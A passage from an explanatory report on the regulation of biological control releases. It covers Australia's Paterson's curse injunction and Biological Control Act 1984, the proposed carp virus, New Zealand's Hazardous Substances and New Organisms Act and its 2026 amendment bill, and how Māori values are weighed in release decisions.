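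The experts will also consider whether the usual method of pest risk analysis suits organisms that people import on purpose. Under that method, a high chance of establishing and spreading counts against an organism, although a classical agent needs to do both. Importers would have to document direct and indirect effects, benefits and uncertainties, which would give regulators more information for weighing a release against the damage the target already does. Neighbouring countries and monitoring after release are not on the list of tasks, but the experts could strengthen the duty to give notice under a general instruction to set requirements for "communication".

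## Australia: the Paterson's curse lawsuit and the Biological Control Act 1984

The Australian lawsuit that helped to prompt the FAO code concerned *Echium plantagineum*, a purple-flowered annual from the Mediterranean. Most graziers call it Paterson's curse, while beekeepers and some graziers in dry country call it Salvation Jane. In 1980 four people obtained an injunction that stopped a national programme to control the plant. Parliament responded with the Biological Control Act 1984, which sets out a public procedure for deciding such conflicts and protects approved releases from lawsuits.

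### A poisonous weed and a honey crop

Whether Paterson's curse is a pest depends largely on rainfall, according to *When important honey plants are invasive weeds* (Crane, 1981). In wetter districts it grows strongly enough to reduce pasture yield, and it can contain enough pyrrolizidine alkaloids to poison sheep, cattle, pigs and horses. In dry areas it is useful feed, and under good management it is about as nutritious as subterranean clover. Its alkaloid content also varies with soil, climate, fertiliser use and growth stage, so two graziers could have quite different experiences of it.

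Beekeepers, by contrast, thought the programme threatened their livelihoods. Their national association, an interested party, told ministers in 1979 that many commercial beekeepers owed a third of their livelihood to the plant in Victoria, half in South Australia and a quarter in New South Wales.

Landholders had little prospect of getting rid of the plant by themselves. According to CSIRO, it produces thousands of seeds per square metre, and the seeds survive for more than seven years. Estimates of the area it covers vary widely. The Centre for Invasive Species Solutions puts it at more than 10 million hectares, while a 1985 government inquiry estimated more than 30 million for the plant and its weedy relatives together.

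### Which court stopped the releases

Biological control of Paterson's curse came up at the Australian Weeds Council in 1971, and CSIRO began surveys in the Mediterranean the next year. *Benefit-Cost Analysis for Biological Control of Echium Weed Species* (Nordblom, Smyth and colleagues, 2001) reports that researchers chose eight candidates from the hundred or more insects recorded on the plant and its relatives. The Australian Agricultural Council, a body of federal and state agriculture ministers, approved the release of two of them, a leaf-mining moth and a flea beetle, in January 1979. Beekeepers protested, and in March the ministers deferred the programme to look at the evidence again.

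Some of that evidence weighed against a release. A South Australian government analysis estimated that control would be worth at most 800,000 Australian dollars a year to pastures in southern Australia and could cost the honey industry up to 2 million. Crane notes that the result might not hold in wetter areas. The ministers decided to go ahead anyway, and CSIRO released the moth in 1980.

The High Court, Australia's highest court, barred further releases of the moth with an interim injunction. Whalan and Kaney, in *Biotechnology and the Law*, cite the unreported judgment, in which Justice Stephen granted the injunction against CSIRO to Ronald MacPerry and three other plaintiffs. Crane, writing only a year after the injunction, also attributes it to the High Court and dates it to July 1980. Nordblom and colleagues instead place it in the Supreme Court of South Australia, while Cullen and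 colleagues mention only a challenge in the High Court. Both courts were involved, at different stages of the same case.

After the High Court granted the original injunction, the case went to the Supreme Court of South Australia, which oversaw a settlement. The parties agreed to discontinue the case, and CSIRO undertook to halt its programme but kept the right to ask for the injunction to be lifted or varied. Because the parties settled, neither court decided after a full trial whether the release was unlawful.

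### Why a few landholders could stop a national programme

The plaintiffs sued in private nuisance, the part of the common law that protects people's use and enjoyment of their land. Cullen and colleagues, drawing on a 1985 paper by Cullen and Delfosse, explain that a landowner could halt a national programme by proving that it unlawfully interfered with that use, even if only on their own property. The government's approval of the release was not a defence.

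The court could protect the plaintiffs only by stopping all releases, because the moths would cross property boundaries. By contrast, an injunction against an ordinary nuisance can often be local. For example, a court can order a factory to reduce its noise at one boundary and leave the business running.

The wider public interest carried little weight. Whalan and Kaney point out that courts deciding nuisance claims consider the plaintiff's likely loss and have little room to consider the public good. They put the potential loss to beekeepers and dry-country graziers at about 1.8 million dollars a year, and the eventual gain to agriculture at up to 35 million. The second figure depends on eradicating the weed, which biological control rarely does, but even a fraction of that gain would have exceeded the plaintiffs' losses. The plaintiffs could still have been right about the dry country,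 where the South Australian study had found that control would cost more than it was worth.

The injunction threatened other programmes too, since most weeds are useful to somebody. Whalan and Kaney also feared that it would tempt impatient landholders to release agents themselves. Such releases avoid both the courts and the host-specificity tests. Somebody in Gippsland, Victoria, had already released a rust fungus against blackberry.

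### Two declarations and a public comparison of harms

The 1984 Act moved the decision from the courts to ministers and gave the public a formal role in it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Biological Control Act 1984*, a compilation of the law as it stood in July 2024, divides the decision into two declarations. The first makes a weed or pest a target, and the second makes a particular natural enemy an agent that people may release against it. The test for an agent excludes any harm from controlling the target itself. Beekeepers who objected unsuccessfully to targeting a plant therefore cannot raise the same objection each time researchers propose another insect.

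Any person or organisation may apply for either declaration. An applicant who wants a plant declared a target must identify it and explain why they think it causes harm and could be controlled biologically. The application then goes to a council of agriculture ministers, which can also start the process itself. If the council rejects an application, the applicant receives notice of the decision and any reasons the ministers gave.

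The final decision belongs to the Commonwealth Biological Control Authority, which in practice is the federal minister who sits on the council. That minister can make a declaration only if the council unanimously recommends it. The *Biological Control Act 1984* originally required only a recommendation, and amendments in 1986 required that it be unanimous. Each state's minister can now block a declaration, so a group that loses nationally may still prevent one by persuading a single state.

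The current definition of the council also includes New Zealand's agriculture minister, although regulations can name a different body if no such council exists. A council with this membership would give New Zealand a veto, which the FAO code never gave to neighbouring countries.

If the ministers recommend a target, the Authority publishes a notice in the government gazette and in at least one newspaper in each state and the Australian Capital Territory. The notice must describe the harm the organism does and any benefits of leaving it uncontrolled. Anyone then has six weeks to write in support or to object, and the Authority must consider these submissions. Objectors do not have to own affected land or limit themselves to scientific arguments. The rules for an agent are similar, except that newspaper notices are optional.

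The Authority may, but need not, order an inquiry if there is evidence that control would harm a person or the environment and nobody has properly investigated it. Again, the council must agree unanimously. The commissioners normally sit in public, take evidence on oath and can summon witnesses. They must assess the benefits and disadvantages "from the broad community viewpoint", which was missing from the nuisance case. The Authority can also have the question sent to the Productivity Commission, the government's economic research and advisory body.

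Under section 20, an organism can be a target only if the Authority is satisfied that it causes harm in the Australian Capital Territory and that biological control is at least likely to work. The Authority must also find either that control throughout Australia would cause no significant harm, or that any harm would be "significantly less" than the harm of leaving the organism uncontrolled. An organism counts as harmful under the Act if controlling it would benefit the public. Whether a plant is legally a pest therefore depends on the balance of interests, and a plant that feeds livestock and bees can still qualify.

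Section 29's test for an agent adds a comparison with the alternatives. If a release would do significant damage, for example by harming native plants, that damage must be significantly less than both the harm from leaving the target alone and the harm from other methods, such as spraying or releasing a different insect.

An applicant needs only to give reasons, but the Authority must be satisfied on every point, so doubt counts against a declaration. Neither test gives separate weight to irreversibility, and the permanence of a loss matters only because it increases the total harm. "Significantly less" has no numerical threshold.

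### Immunity, and the losses it leaves uncovered

Section 36 bars the kind of lawsuit that stopped the moth. Once an agent has been through the procedure, nobody may sue to prevent a release that complies with the declaration, or claim damages for losses it causes in a state or territory. The section also prevents anyone from using an injunction granted before the declaration to stop releases of that agent in the Australian Capital Territory, a provision that closely matches CSIRO's situation when Parliament passed the Act.

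The one exception allows a person to claim damages if the loss resulted from a significant effect on other organisms, recognised specialists in Australia knew of that possible effect or had reason to expect it, and the Authority did not take it into account. A person therefore has no claim for harm from an effect that the Authority considered and accepted, or that no specialist could have expected.

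This gives applicants and officials a good reason to put every known risk on the record. It also leaves the losses from honest scientific error with whoever suffers them, although people harmed by an unforeseen effect probably had the least chance to object beforehand. A beekeeper's loss from the target's decline is the sort of effect the Authority will have considered, so the beekeeper would have to rely on government assistance.

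Parliament could not make this protection national by itself, because its constitutional powers limited the Act to the Australian Capital Territory and certain external territories. If an insect crossed into a state without a similar law, the people who released it could still have been sued under common law. The scheme therefore needed matching laws in each state. Whalan and Kaney reported in 1986 that only New South Wales had made much progress and that some governments faced lobbying against the change. According to Cullen and colleagues, every state parliament eventually passed a matching law.

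Section 53 allows the Authority to revoke a declaration if the council unanimously approves. Revoking the declaration of a target also ends the declaration of any agent that has no other target. Revocation affects only the legal position of later releases. The Act does not require anyone to monitor an agent after release.

Section 56 also gives only limited rights of appeal. People may ask a tribunal to review a refusal to hold an inquiry, an emergency declaration, a revocation, or a decision on a target or agent that contradicts an inquiry's findings. Objectors cannot appeal a declaration that follows an inquiry's advice, so the inquiry is a beekeeper's main opportunity to change the result.

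### The 1985 inquiry and the insects that followed

The first inquiry under the Act concerned Paterson's curse. The Industries Assistance Commission (1985), the federal body that then advised on assistance to industries, completed its report on 30 September 1985 and found that the benefits of national control outweighed the costs by 10.5 to 1. Ministers then declared the plant and the agents under the Act, so the programme could resume.

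The inquiry's own estimates partly supported the dry-country graziers' case. For each district, it estimated how removing the weed would change the number of animals pastures could carry. Nordblom and colleagues, who reused these estimates, report that they ranged from a gain of 20 per cent to a loss of 10 per cent. The inquiry therefore expected successful control to leave graziers in some districts worse off. The national total still favoured control because the gains elsewhere were much larger.

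The Act allows an inquiry to consider whether people who lose from a declaration should receive assistance, and the Authority can ask it to. According to Whalan and Kaney, the presiding commissioner preferred to leave that question until the programme had taken effect, because it was unclear whether the harm would justify help. They mention an existing rural adjustment scheme as a possible source of money, but found that nobody had given much thought to how assistance would work or who would pay for it. Neither Cullen and colleagues nor Nordblom and colleagues mention any later payment. Waiting for evidence of harm was reasonable, but it meant that the beekeepers gave up their power to stop the programme before anyone had promised them anything. With a ratio of 10.5 to 1, the winners could have compensated them and still come out well ahead.

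The dispute delayed the programme by several years. Contributions from CSIRO and the state departments, which had reached about 259,000 dollars in 1981, fell to zero between 1983 and 1986, and the successful releases took place from 1992 onwards. The wait for state laws may have contributed to the delay after 1985.

CSIRO and its partners had successfully released six insect species by 2001. The most important was the crown weevil, *Mogulones larvatus*, which attacks the plant early in its growth and severely reduces the number of stems, and therefore of flowers and seeds. Researchers confirmed that 400 of about 1,000 releases had survived into later seasons. The weevil was limiting the weed at two of the oldest sites and was close to controlling it at many newer ones.

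The weevil does best where the first good autumn rain comes early, because its life cycle then matches the plant's. Nordblom and colleagues assumed that the weevil could eventually remove 90 per cent of the economic loss in districts where that rain usually comes in March, but only 32 per cent where it comes in May, as in much of Western Australia. They projected that annual benefits would grow from almost nothing in 2000 to about 73 million dollars by 2015, and that by then the programme would have returned 14 dollars for every dollar spent.

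These were forecasts, and four of the five researchers worked for CSIRO, which ran the programme. They counted extra grazing as the benefit and research as the cost, but left out lost honey income. Including it would not have changed the conclusion, because even a loss of 1.8 million dollars a year is small compared with the projected gain. A national review in 2006 estimated the return at 52 to 1, and Cullen and colleagues report that control has steadily improved since. On this evidence, the inquiry was right that the programme would bring a net national benefit, and was probably too cautious about its size.

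### Why agencies seldom use the Act

Use of the Act is voluntary. Section 52 preserves the lawfulness of any release that would have been lawful without the Act, so an agency needs a declaration only if it wants immunity. CSIRO researchers warned in 1984 that the costs of advertising and of being represented at inquiries could hinder programmes. Cullen and colleagues say the Act was later neglected because the process is complex and a public inquiry is expensive. The only other weed they count as having gone through the process is blackberry. Specialists generally recommend the Act for programmes against vertebrate pests, and agencies used it to release rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus.

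The original Act covered only the release of live organisms, so it was unclear whether it applied to viruses. In *Second Reading*, a 2016 speech to the federal parliament, Pitt explained that most scientists did not consider viruses to be organisms because they cannot reproduce without a host. Parliament amended the Act that year to name viruses. South Australia considered a matching change to its own law, which Pederick described in *Biological Control (Miscellanous) Amendment Bill* as part of the national scheme.

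For most weeds, an informal procedure now serves the Act's intended purpose. Researchers consult everyone who might have an interest in a weed, then nominate it as a target and explain how serious any conflicts are. A subcommittee of the National Biosecurity Committee, which brings together federal and state officials, then decides whether to support the nomination, though its support has no legal force. Minor conflicts can usually be resolved at this stage, but a serious one may lead researchers to withdraw the nomination or turn to the Act.

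The informal route is cheaper than an inquiry, but an agent released this way has no immunity under section 36, so a landholder could in principle still bring the kind of action that succeeded in 1980. Nobody has yet tested the Act in court. The informal route may also discourage researchers from proposing targets that would have passed a public inquiry comfortably, such as Paterson's curse, judging by its own figures.

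Every release must also meet the requirements of two other laws, which cover the agent's safety. The agriculture department assesses agents under the Biosecurity Act 2015, which aims to reduce biosecurity risk to a very low level, but not to zero. Its assessors combine the likelihood that an agent will harm other species and the seriousness of that harm into a single risk rating. A rating of "very low" or "negligible" is acceptable, and a higher one is acceptable only if restrictions can reduce it to that level. The environment minister must also add the species to a list of live organisms that people may import, under Part 13A of the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999.

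The biosecurity test sets a maximum level of risk, whereas the 1984 Act compares harms. An insect that would do moderate damage to a native plant could pass section 29 if its target was doing far more damage, but it would still fail the biosecurity test. A declaration under the 1984 Act would not permit its release, because under section 5 the Act does not authorise anything the other two laws forbid. Approval of most agents therefore depends on host-specificity test results, and the size of the weed problem mainly affects whether anyone funds the research.

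### The carp virus in 2026

The federal government is considering releasing another virus, cyprinid herpesvirus 3, to control the common carp that dominate many Australian rivers. Planning began in 2016. The main research report appeared in November 2022. It suggested that the virus could reduce carp numbers by up to 60 per cent, according to the Department of Agriculture's *Carp biological control program*, but recommended more work before any decision. In February 2026 Power FM's *Carp Virus Decision Delayed until 2028* reported that ministers would not decide until 2028, a decade after supporters had first hoped to release the virus.

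No decision on the carp virus had been made by 5 August 2026, when the Department of Agriculture last revised its *Carp Biological Control Program Updates*. Research had begun on five of seven priority questions, including the risk to other species and how the virus would spread. In 2024 the programme's scientific advisers had discussed further tests on a few fish species, including Murray cod and silver perch. Even a virus that infects only carp could do indirect harm, because large numbers of dead fish can foul the water and use up its oxygen. The environment department will therefore assess the effects of the carcasses over time and across the landscape.

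Advisers recognised in 2023 that any field trial would probably have to be overseas because of the approvals needed in Australia. An overseas trial would leave uncertainty about how the virus behaves in Australian rivers, but a trial in an open river could spread the virus permanently.

The virus needs approval under four federal laws: the 1984 Act, the two that govern ordinary agents, and the code for registering pesticides and veterinary medicines. All of the country's agriculture ministers will make the final decision. The department expects to begin a new cost-benefit analysis in late 2026, together with research on combining the virus with other ways of controlling carp.

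## New Zealand: public hearings and minimum standards under the 1996 Act

New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 lets anyone who makes a written submission on a proposed release insist on a public hearing, whereas Australia holds a public inquiry into a release only if the agriculture ministers unanimously agree to one. The Act also lists harms that no benefit can outweigh. The Environmental Protection Authority (EPA), a government agency, has decided applications since 2011, when it took over from the Environmental Risk Management Authority.

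### A ban on every new species

Section 2A of the *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996* (New Zealand Legislation, 1996) defines a species as "new" if it was not present in the country immediately before 29 July 1998. Nobody may import, field test or release a new organism without approval, so the regulator can stop a release without evidence of danger. A species brought in illegally before that date also counts as new. The one named exception is rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, which Australian agencies released under Australia's 1984 Act.

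An approval covers a species, or another group the EPA chooses, and not just one applicant's shipment. Once the EPA has approved an insect for full release, it is no longer legally a new organism, and this Act does not stop anyone else from releasing it. The approval extends to every population in the group unless the EPA excludes some. This could affect safety, because populations of one species can differ in host range, as the two sources of gorse pod moth did.

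### From application to hearing

Anyone may apply to release an agent. Many applications for weed agents come from Landcare Research, an institute that develops such agents, but farmers' groups have applied too. According to Landcare Research's *Applications to release biocontrol agents*, applicants first consult people with an interest in the release, including Māori groups, and an EPA adviser comments on drafts until the application is ready.

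The application must identify the agent and any organisms that cannot be separated from it, such as microbes it carries. It must describe all possible adverse effects on the environment, the agent's relationship to species already in New Zealand, and its intended use. It must also report what certain other governments decided about the same organism.

The Act allows rapid approval without public notice only if the EPA is satisfied that the organism is highly unlikely to form a self-sustaining population. A classical agent cannot qualify because it is meant to form one. The EPA must therefore notify the public within 10 working days of receiving the application. Anyone then has 30 working days to make a submission, without having to show that the release would affect them. The EPA must also consult the Department of Conservation and have "particular regard" to its views.

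The EPA must hold a hearing if any submitter asks to be heard. The hearing is public, and submitters can speak and call evidence. The EPA can summon witnesses and decides whether to allow cross-examination. A committee with expertise in the subject then decides the application. The environment minister approves the committee's members but cannot tell them how to decide, although the Act separately allows the minister to take over some applications.

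The hearing must start within 30 working days of the close of submissions, and the EPA must announce its decision within 30 working days of the end of the hearing. Landcare Research gives the total as 100 working days, or about five months, unless the EPA needs more information. That is much quicker than the two-year average in Australia, but the comparison probably overstates New Zealand's speed, because New Zealand starts counting only when the application is complete. After approval, the agent stays in containment until the Ministry for Primary Industries has evidence that it is the right species and free of disease.

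The applicant and anyone who made a submission can appeal to the High Court, but only on a point of law. As Environment Guide's *Appeals to the High Court* (2015) explains, nobody can appeal the merits, so a botanist who thinks the EPA misjudged a feeding test cannot ask a judge to reassess the results. An appeal can succeed if the regulator reasoned badly, as in *Bleakley v Environmental Risk Management Authority*, where the appellant won because the authority had not applied its official methodology or stated which criteria it had relied on. The Act does not allow anyone to challenge a decision on the ground that the methodology itself is inadequate.

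### Harms that no benefit can outweigh

Section 36 sets the minimum standards. The EPA must decline an application if the organism is likely to:

- cause significant displacement of any native species within its natural habitat
- cause significant deterioration of natural habitats
- cause significant adverse effects on human health and safety
- cause a significant adverse effect on New Zealand's "inherent genetic diversity"
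- cause disease, be a parasite or become a carrier of disease, unless that is the purpose of the release.

Without the exception in the last standard, the EPA would have to refuse every parasitic wasp and rust fungus.

The words "likely" and "significant" narrow these standards considerably. An insect that feeds lightly on a native plant in a cage does not fail the first standard, which concerns the displacement of a species, not damage to individual plants. A small chance of a disaster does not trigger automatic refusal either, but the EPA has to consider it when comparing the release's good and bad effects. It considers harm to garden plants, crops and honey in the same way, because the first standard protects only native species.

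Under section 38, the EPA can approve an organism that meets the minimum standards only if its positive effects outweigh its adverse ones. The EPA must also consider whether the organism could form an "undesirable self-sustaining population" and how easy it would be to eradicate.

A government order from 1998 sets out how to make the comparison. The clauses quoted in Environment Guide's *Assessment procedure* (2015) require the EPA to assess the probability and magnitude of each adverse effect and to state how uncertain the estimates are. The EPA must count non-monetary costs and benefits as well as monetary ones, and consider how they fall on different groups, places and periods. In a dispute like the one over Paterson's curse, it would have to consider the beekeepers' losses separately from the national total, but it would not have to compensate the beekeepers.

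The order also requires the EPA to consider how far people's exposure to a risk is involuntary, and whether the risk will persist, can spread uncontrollably and has irreversible effects. Almost any harm from an established agent would have all four features. These factors therefore do little to help the EPA tell a safe agent from a dangerous one, but they give it a reason to demand stronger evidence for a biological control agent than for an organism that people can retrieve.

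Section 7 adds a general duty to take into account "the need for caution in managing adverse effects" when the science is uncertain. The duty does not require refusal whenever there is doubt. It seems to cover the effects of the release but not those of the weed. Preventing further damage by the weed counts only as a benefit of approving the release.

The order limits the comparison to costs and benefits that relate to New Zealand, so it excludes harm in other countries. However, the Act separately requires the EPA to take account of international obligations. The exclusion matters less than it did on Nevis, because New Zealand has no close neighbours.

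### The burden of proof in practice

The applicant has to supply the evidence, and the EPA may decline an application if there is too little information to assess the adverse effects. An objector can therefore succeed by showing that an important test is missing, without proving that the agent would do harm. Once the evidence is adequate, the EPA judges whether serious harm is likely and, if not, whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risks, so the applicant does not have to rule out all harm.

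New Zealand therefore allows much more harm than Australia's biosecurity test does. The EPA could in principle approve an insect that would do moderate damage to a native plant if the insect would sufficiently reduce the damage done by the weed.

### Two insects against tutsan

Settlers brought tutsan, a yellow-flowered shrub, to New Zealand as a garden plant in the 1800s. It was out of control by 1924 and has been a growing problem for hill-country farmers since the 1950s. Livestock will not eat it, and even a small patch is hard to clear. The farmer-led Tutsan Action Group applied to release a moth whose larvae eat the seeds inside the fruit and a beetle whose larvae can strip the plant of its leaves.

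The EPA approved both the moth and the beetle in 2016. According to its announcement, republished by Scoop as *Moth and beetle join forces in the fight against tutsan*, all 13 submissions supported the moth, but two opposed the beetle. The dispute was therefore about the beetle, not about whether to control tutsan, which people were already forbidden to sell or propagate. The announcement does not give the objectors' reasons or the EPA's response.

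The EPA saw value in releasing both the moth and the beetle because they feed on different parts of tutsan and together should do more damage than either alone. But the beetle brings its own risk to other plants, and the benefit it adds depends on how much tutsan the moth would leave. Still, nobody could know beforehand whether the moth would establish, and a second agent was some insurance against failure.

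The EPA also noted that the insects would spread by themselves and find isolated plants that landowners could not easily reach. It made a similar case on 24 February 2026, when it announced that it had approved a leaf-feeding beetle to control Chilean flame creeper, an invasive vine. In Scoop's *Environmental Protection Authority* (2026), an EPA manager describes the beetle as a low-maintenance solution for hard-to-access areas.

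### What an application costs

Ehlers, Caradus and Fowler estimated the costs of approval in 2020. According to Landcare Research's *Applying to Release Weed Biocontrol Agents*, which summarises their paper, the EPA charged 23,000 New Zealand dollars to assess a weed agent, less than its full costs, because the public benefits from these releases. The total regulatory cost averaged 55,550 dollars per agent. Besides the EPA's charge, applicants pay to draft the application, consult experts and Māori, answer submissions and attend the hearing.

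Getting an agent to approval costs about 364,550 dollars in total when New Zealand is the first country to study it, and regulation accounts for 15 per cent of that. When other countries have already done much of the research, the total falls to 138,300 dollars and the regulatory share rises to about 40 per cent. Regulation therefore adds proportionally more to the cost of the cheapest projects, but even then it costs little compared with the losses from a widespread weed.

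Fowler had feared that the new system would cause some programmes to fail, and later said he was pleased to have been wrong. Landcare Research calls the system the envy of many practitioners overseas and reports that the EPA approved 13 biological control agents in five years. As a frequent and successful applicant, it has reason to be satisfied. A long run of approvals could mean that the regulator is lenient or that applicants drop doubtful insects early. The second explanation is plausible because applicants have to pay for the research and the EPA comments on their drafts.

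### Full release and conditional release

The EPA's control over an agent largely ends with a full approval. Section 38 requires it to grant that approval "without controls", so it cannot make the applicant monitor the agent or prepare for problems. The applicant normally only has to report the first release within a month. If surveys later reveal unexpected harm, the EPA cannot reassess the approval, because section 62 covers organisms in containment and those released with controls, but not those with full approval.

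The Act makes people liable for damage from an unlawful release, even if they took reasonable care. A company that breaks the rules can also face a penalty of 10 million dollars or more. These provisions do not apply to someone who releases an approved agent lawfully, so a person harmed by an honest mistake in the host-specificity tests has no claim under them.

Since 2003, the EPA has been able to grant a conditional release instead. It can then require monitoring and contingency plans, limit where the organism goes and who may use it, or set a date for review. These controls could be useful for an agent whose effects are uncertain, but conditional release works better for organisms that people can still find and collect. A conditional approval normally expires after five years at most, and the user must then dispose of the organism unless the EPA has granted another approval. Disposal is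 impossible once an insect has spread across a region. The EPA can avoid a fixed expiry date by stating that the approval does not expire, but the approval then lasts only as long as its last control.

### The 2026 amendment bill

On 11 May 2026 the government introduced the *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Bill* to amend the Act. The bill followed a 2024 review of how farmers and growers get access to agricultural products. Many of its main changes concern chemicals, but it would also change the procedure for new organisms.

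| Matter | 1996 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Required for all release applications outside the rapid procedures | For "certain applications", required if the EPA expects significant public interest |
| Hearing | Required if any submitter asks for one | Required if it would assist the decision |
| Decisions without public notice | Chief executive can decide some types | Chief executive could decide any type |
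| Moving from conditional to full release | Needs a full release application | Simpler procedure if the organism meets set criteria |
| Approval not yet used | Lapses after five years, with one extension of up to five | Up to three extensions of up to five years each |

The bill's policy statement does not list the "certain applications", so it leaves open how many biological control releases would lose automatic public notice.

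In *Amendment Proposed To Streamline Hazardous Substance And New Organism Approvals*, Grigg (2026), the environment minister, argued for the government that the existing system manages risk effectively but is too slow and complex, and that the changes would not weaken protection for people or the environment. There is a reasonable case for the change to hearings, because one person can currently force a hearing even when a written submission has already covered everything they have to say, and the applicant has to pay to attend.

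The case for speed is weaker for biological control than for chemicals. Weed agents already receive a decision in about five months, and one of the main applicants says the system works well. The government also had little evidence about the bill's effects. In the Ministry for the Environment's *HSNO and ACVM Amendment Bills* (2026), a set of cabinet documents, officials who reviewed the impact analysis found that it only "partially meets" the required standard and that figures for costs and benefits were largely missing. The ministry had consulted industry and one Māori committee, but not environmental groups. The Ministry for the Environment's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Bill* (2026), an official disclosure statement, explains that the ministry skipped wider public consultation because it had expected to introduce the bill before the end of 2025.

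A more basic objection is that the EPA would have to predict public interest before the public had heard of the application. Public notice is useful partly because it reaches people whom officials don't know about, such as a grower who depends on a minor crop or a botanist who has found a new population of a rare plant. Such a person's objection may be right even if nobody else objects. Restricting notice would also restrict appeals, because only the parties and people who made submissions can appeal on a point of law. According to the disclosure statement, the bill does not alter appeal rights. If the EPA did not invite submissions, an outsider would probably have to seek judicial review instead.

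With the easier path from conditional to full release, the EPA might use conditional release more often if applicants knew that good monitoring results would lead to full approval without a second complete application. But an agent could already have spread widely by then, so a poor result might come too late to prevent the harm. Under the longer extensions, an applicant could release an insect up to 20 years after its approval, relying on tests that took no account of plants discovered or newly threatened in the meantime.

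The bill would also tighten some rules by letting the EPA reassess more approvals for new organisms, change or revoke them, and suspend activities in some circumstances. As with revocation in Australia, these powers would affect only later releases. Ministers dropped several other changes that had depended on a separate Gene Technology Bill.

The government had wanted to pass the new organisms bill before the 2026 election. A companion bill on agricultural compounds and veterinary medicines passed its final reading on 23 September, according to New Zealand Government's *Fewer hoops to get innovative agchems to farmers and growers* (2026), which does not mention the new organisms bill. It is unclear whether Parliament passed that bill before the election. If not, the new Parliament would have to revive it. Even if it passed, most of its provisions would take effect only when the government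 set a date, or two years after the bill became law, because officials first had to write new regulations and forms. Applicants at the end of 2026 were therefore probably still working under the existing rules on notice and hearings.

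## Māori values and the Treaty of Waitangi in release decisions

New Zealand's 1996 Act also requires the EPA to consider how a release would affect Māori, the country's indigenous people. This duty rests partly on the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. The Treaty's English and Māori texts differ, and statutes usually refer to its "principles" rather than its wording. According to Environment Guide's *Section 8*, these principles include a duty on both sides to act reasonably and in good faith.

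A few Māori terms recur in the decisions:

- An *iwi* is a tribe, and a *hapū* is a smaller group within one.
- *Mana whenua* are the iwi or hapū with customary authority over an area.
- *Taonga* are treasured things, and a taonga species is a plant or animal that Māori treasure.
- *Kaitiakitanga* is the duty to look after the natural world for later generations.
- *Whakapapa* is genealogy, which in Māori thought links people to native plants and animals as well as to each other.
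- *Mauri* is the life force of a living thing or a place.

### What "take into account" requires

Section 6(d) of the Act requires decision-makers to "take into account" the relationship of Māori with their ancestral lands, water, sacred sites, valued plants and animals, and other taonga. Section 8 requires the same for the principles of the Treaty. Section 5 has stronger wording, requiring decision-makers to "recognise and provide for" two general principles, one of which concerns people's ability to provide for their own economic, social and cultural well-being. Environment Guide's *Purpose and Principles* explains that decision-makers must make actual provision for the matters in section 5, but only have to consider those in section 6 and weigh them against each other.

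Cultural harm is also missing from the Act's list of harms that no benefit can outweigh, and the list protects native species whether or not Māori treasure them.

The leading case on these duties is *Bleakley v Environmental Risk Management Authority* (2001), which concerned genetically modified cattle. The appeal succeeded because of how the regulator had handled its methodology, but the judges mostly sided with the regulator on Māori values.

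Māori Law Review's *April 2001 Contents* (2001) describes a proposal by AgResearch, a research institute, to field-test cattle that carried a human DNA sequence. AgResearch hoped their milk would help research into multiple sclerosis. The institute stood on the ancestral land of a hapū called Ngāti Wairere, who believed that mixing the two species interfered with the whakapapa and mauri of both. They warned that the trial would desecrate the land and could make people ill or kill them. The regulator approved the trial in July 2000 by a split decision. The majority accepted that the hapū's beliefs left no room for compromise, but doubted that the illness would occur and decided that the knowledge gained would outweigh the harm. The minority thought that nobody had properly weighed the cultural risks.

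Justice McGechan held that taonga include beliefs as well as physical things. He thought it very unlikely that Parliament had meant the regulator to consider how Māori felt about a hill but ignore whakapapa. However, the regulator only had to weigh these beliefs with the other factors, and could give them "considerable, moderate, little, or no weight at all". The Treaty also requires active protection of taonga, but only as far as is reasonable. Refusing the trial was the only way to protect these beliefs, and the regulator was entitled to decide that refusal went beyond what was reasonable. It was also entitled to ask for evidence that people would become ill.

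The regulator would have broken the law if it had decided that spiritual beliefs could never prevail. McGechan suggested that they might prevail if an application offered New Zealand less benefit, had weaker containment and faced stronger evidence of harm to health. Justice Goddard went further and thought that active protection might sometimes require a decision that followed Māori spiritual belief. When the regulator asked the court how to measure and balance spiritual values, she replied that there could be "no blueprint" for every case.

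All the differences McGechan listed in his example concern something other than the belief itself, so an objection based on belief alone would probably fail against a release with large benefits. The Act's requirement of caution does not help objectors much either. According to Environment Guide, the court said it covers scientific and technical uncertainty but not social or ethical uncertainty.

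### Whether anyone can weigh spiritual harm consistently

After *Bleakley*, two committees could give the same belief different weights without either making a legal error. Applicants and objectors can both reasonably complain about this. But the Act also requires the EPA to take into account the "intrinsic value of ecosystems", which also has no agreed scale. A fixed scale for spiritual harm would make decisions more uniform, but it would have to treat the beliefs of different iwi as interchangeable.

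Regulators can follow a more consistent procedure. Evidence can help them decide whether people will become ill, whereas Ngāti Wairere are the best judges of whether an act violates their whakapapa. The regulator then has to decide how much the violation counts and explain why. This last step has some legal force after *Bleakley*, where the court sent the decision back partly because the regulator had not stated its criteria.

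Spiritual harm has carried more weight under the Resource Management Act, New Zealand's main planning law, which requires decision-makers to "recognise and provide for" Māori relationships with land and water. In one case, reported by Gibson in the *New Zealand Herald*, a council wanted to build gates across a tidal inlet near Auckland. The Environment Court found that holding back the tide would cause the spirit of the water to decay. This finding and the loss of bird habitat helped to block the project. Even that law gives Māori no veto, as a court confirmed in a case about a port, *Te Runanga o Ngai Te Rangi Iwi Trust and Others* (vLex).

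Scoop's *Work progressing on Treaty principles amendments to HSNO* reports that the government wanted Māori values to have "adequate and transparent weighting" under the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996. Parliament amended the Act in 2003 to give the regulator's Māori advisory committee a basis in law, but decision-makers were still required only to "take into account" the principles of the Treaty.

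### The advisory committee and early engagement

The committee, Ngā Kaihautū Tikanga Taiao, has existed since 1998. The EPA's board appoints its four to eight members, who advise on policies and applications. A separate committee makes the decisions. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Auckland Council pest plant biological control*, explains that the members do not claim to represent all Māori, because views differ between iwi and even between families. They try to make sure the EPA hears those views. They consider how an application would affect the environment, culture, health, economic development and the Treaty. When an application is especially important to Māori, the members can call in experts on Māori custom, Māori knowledge and the Treaty.

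Some applications also receive a separate cultural assessment. The EPA can help an applicant set up a reference group, usually three to five Māori specialists, and the applicant normally pays for it. The application for a lace bug to control woolly nightshade, a South American weed, included a cultural impact assessment written in 2008.

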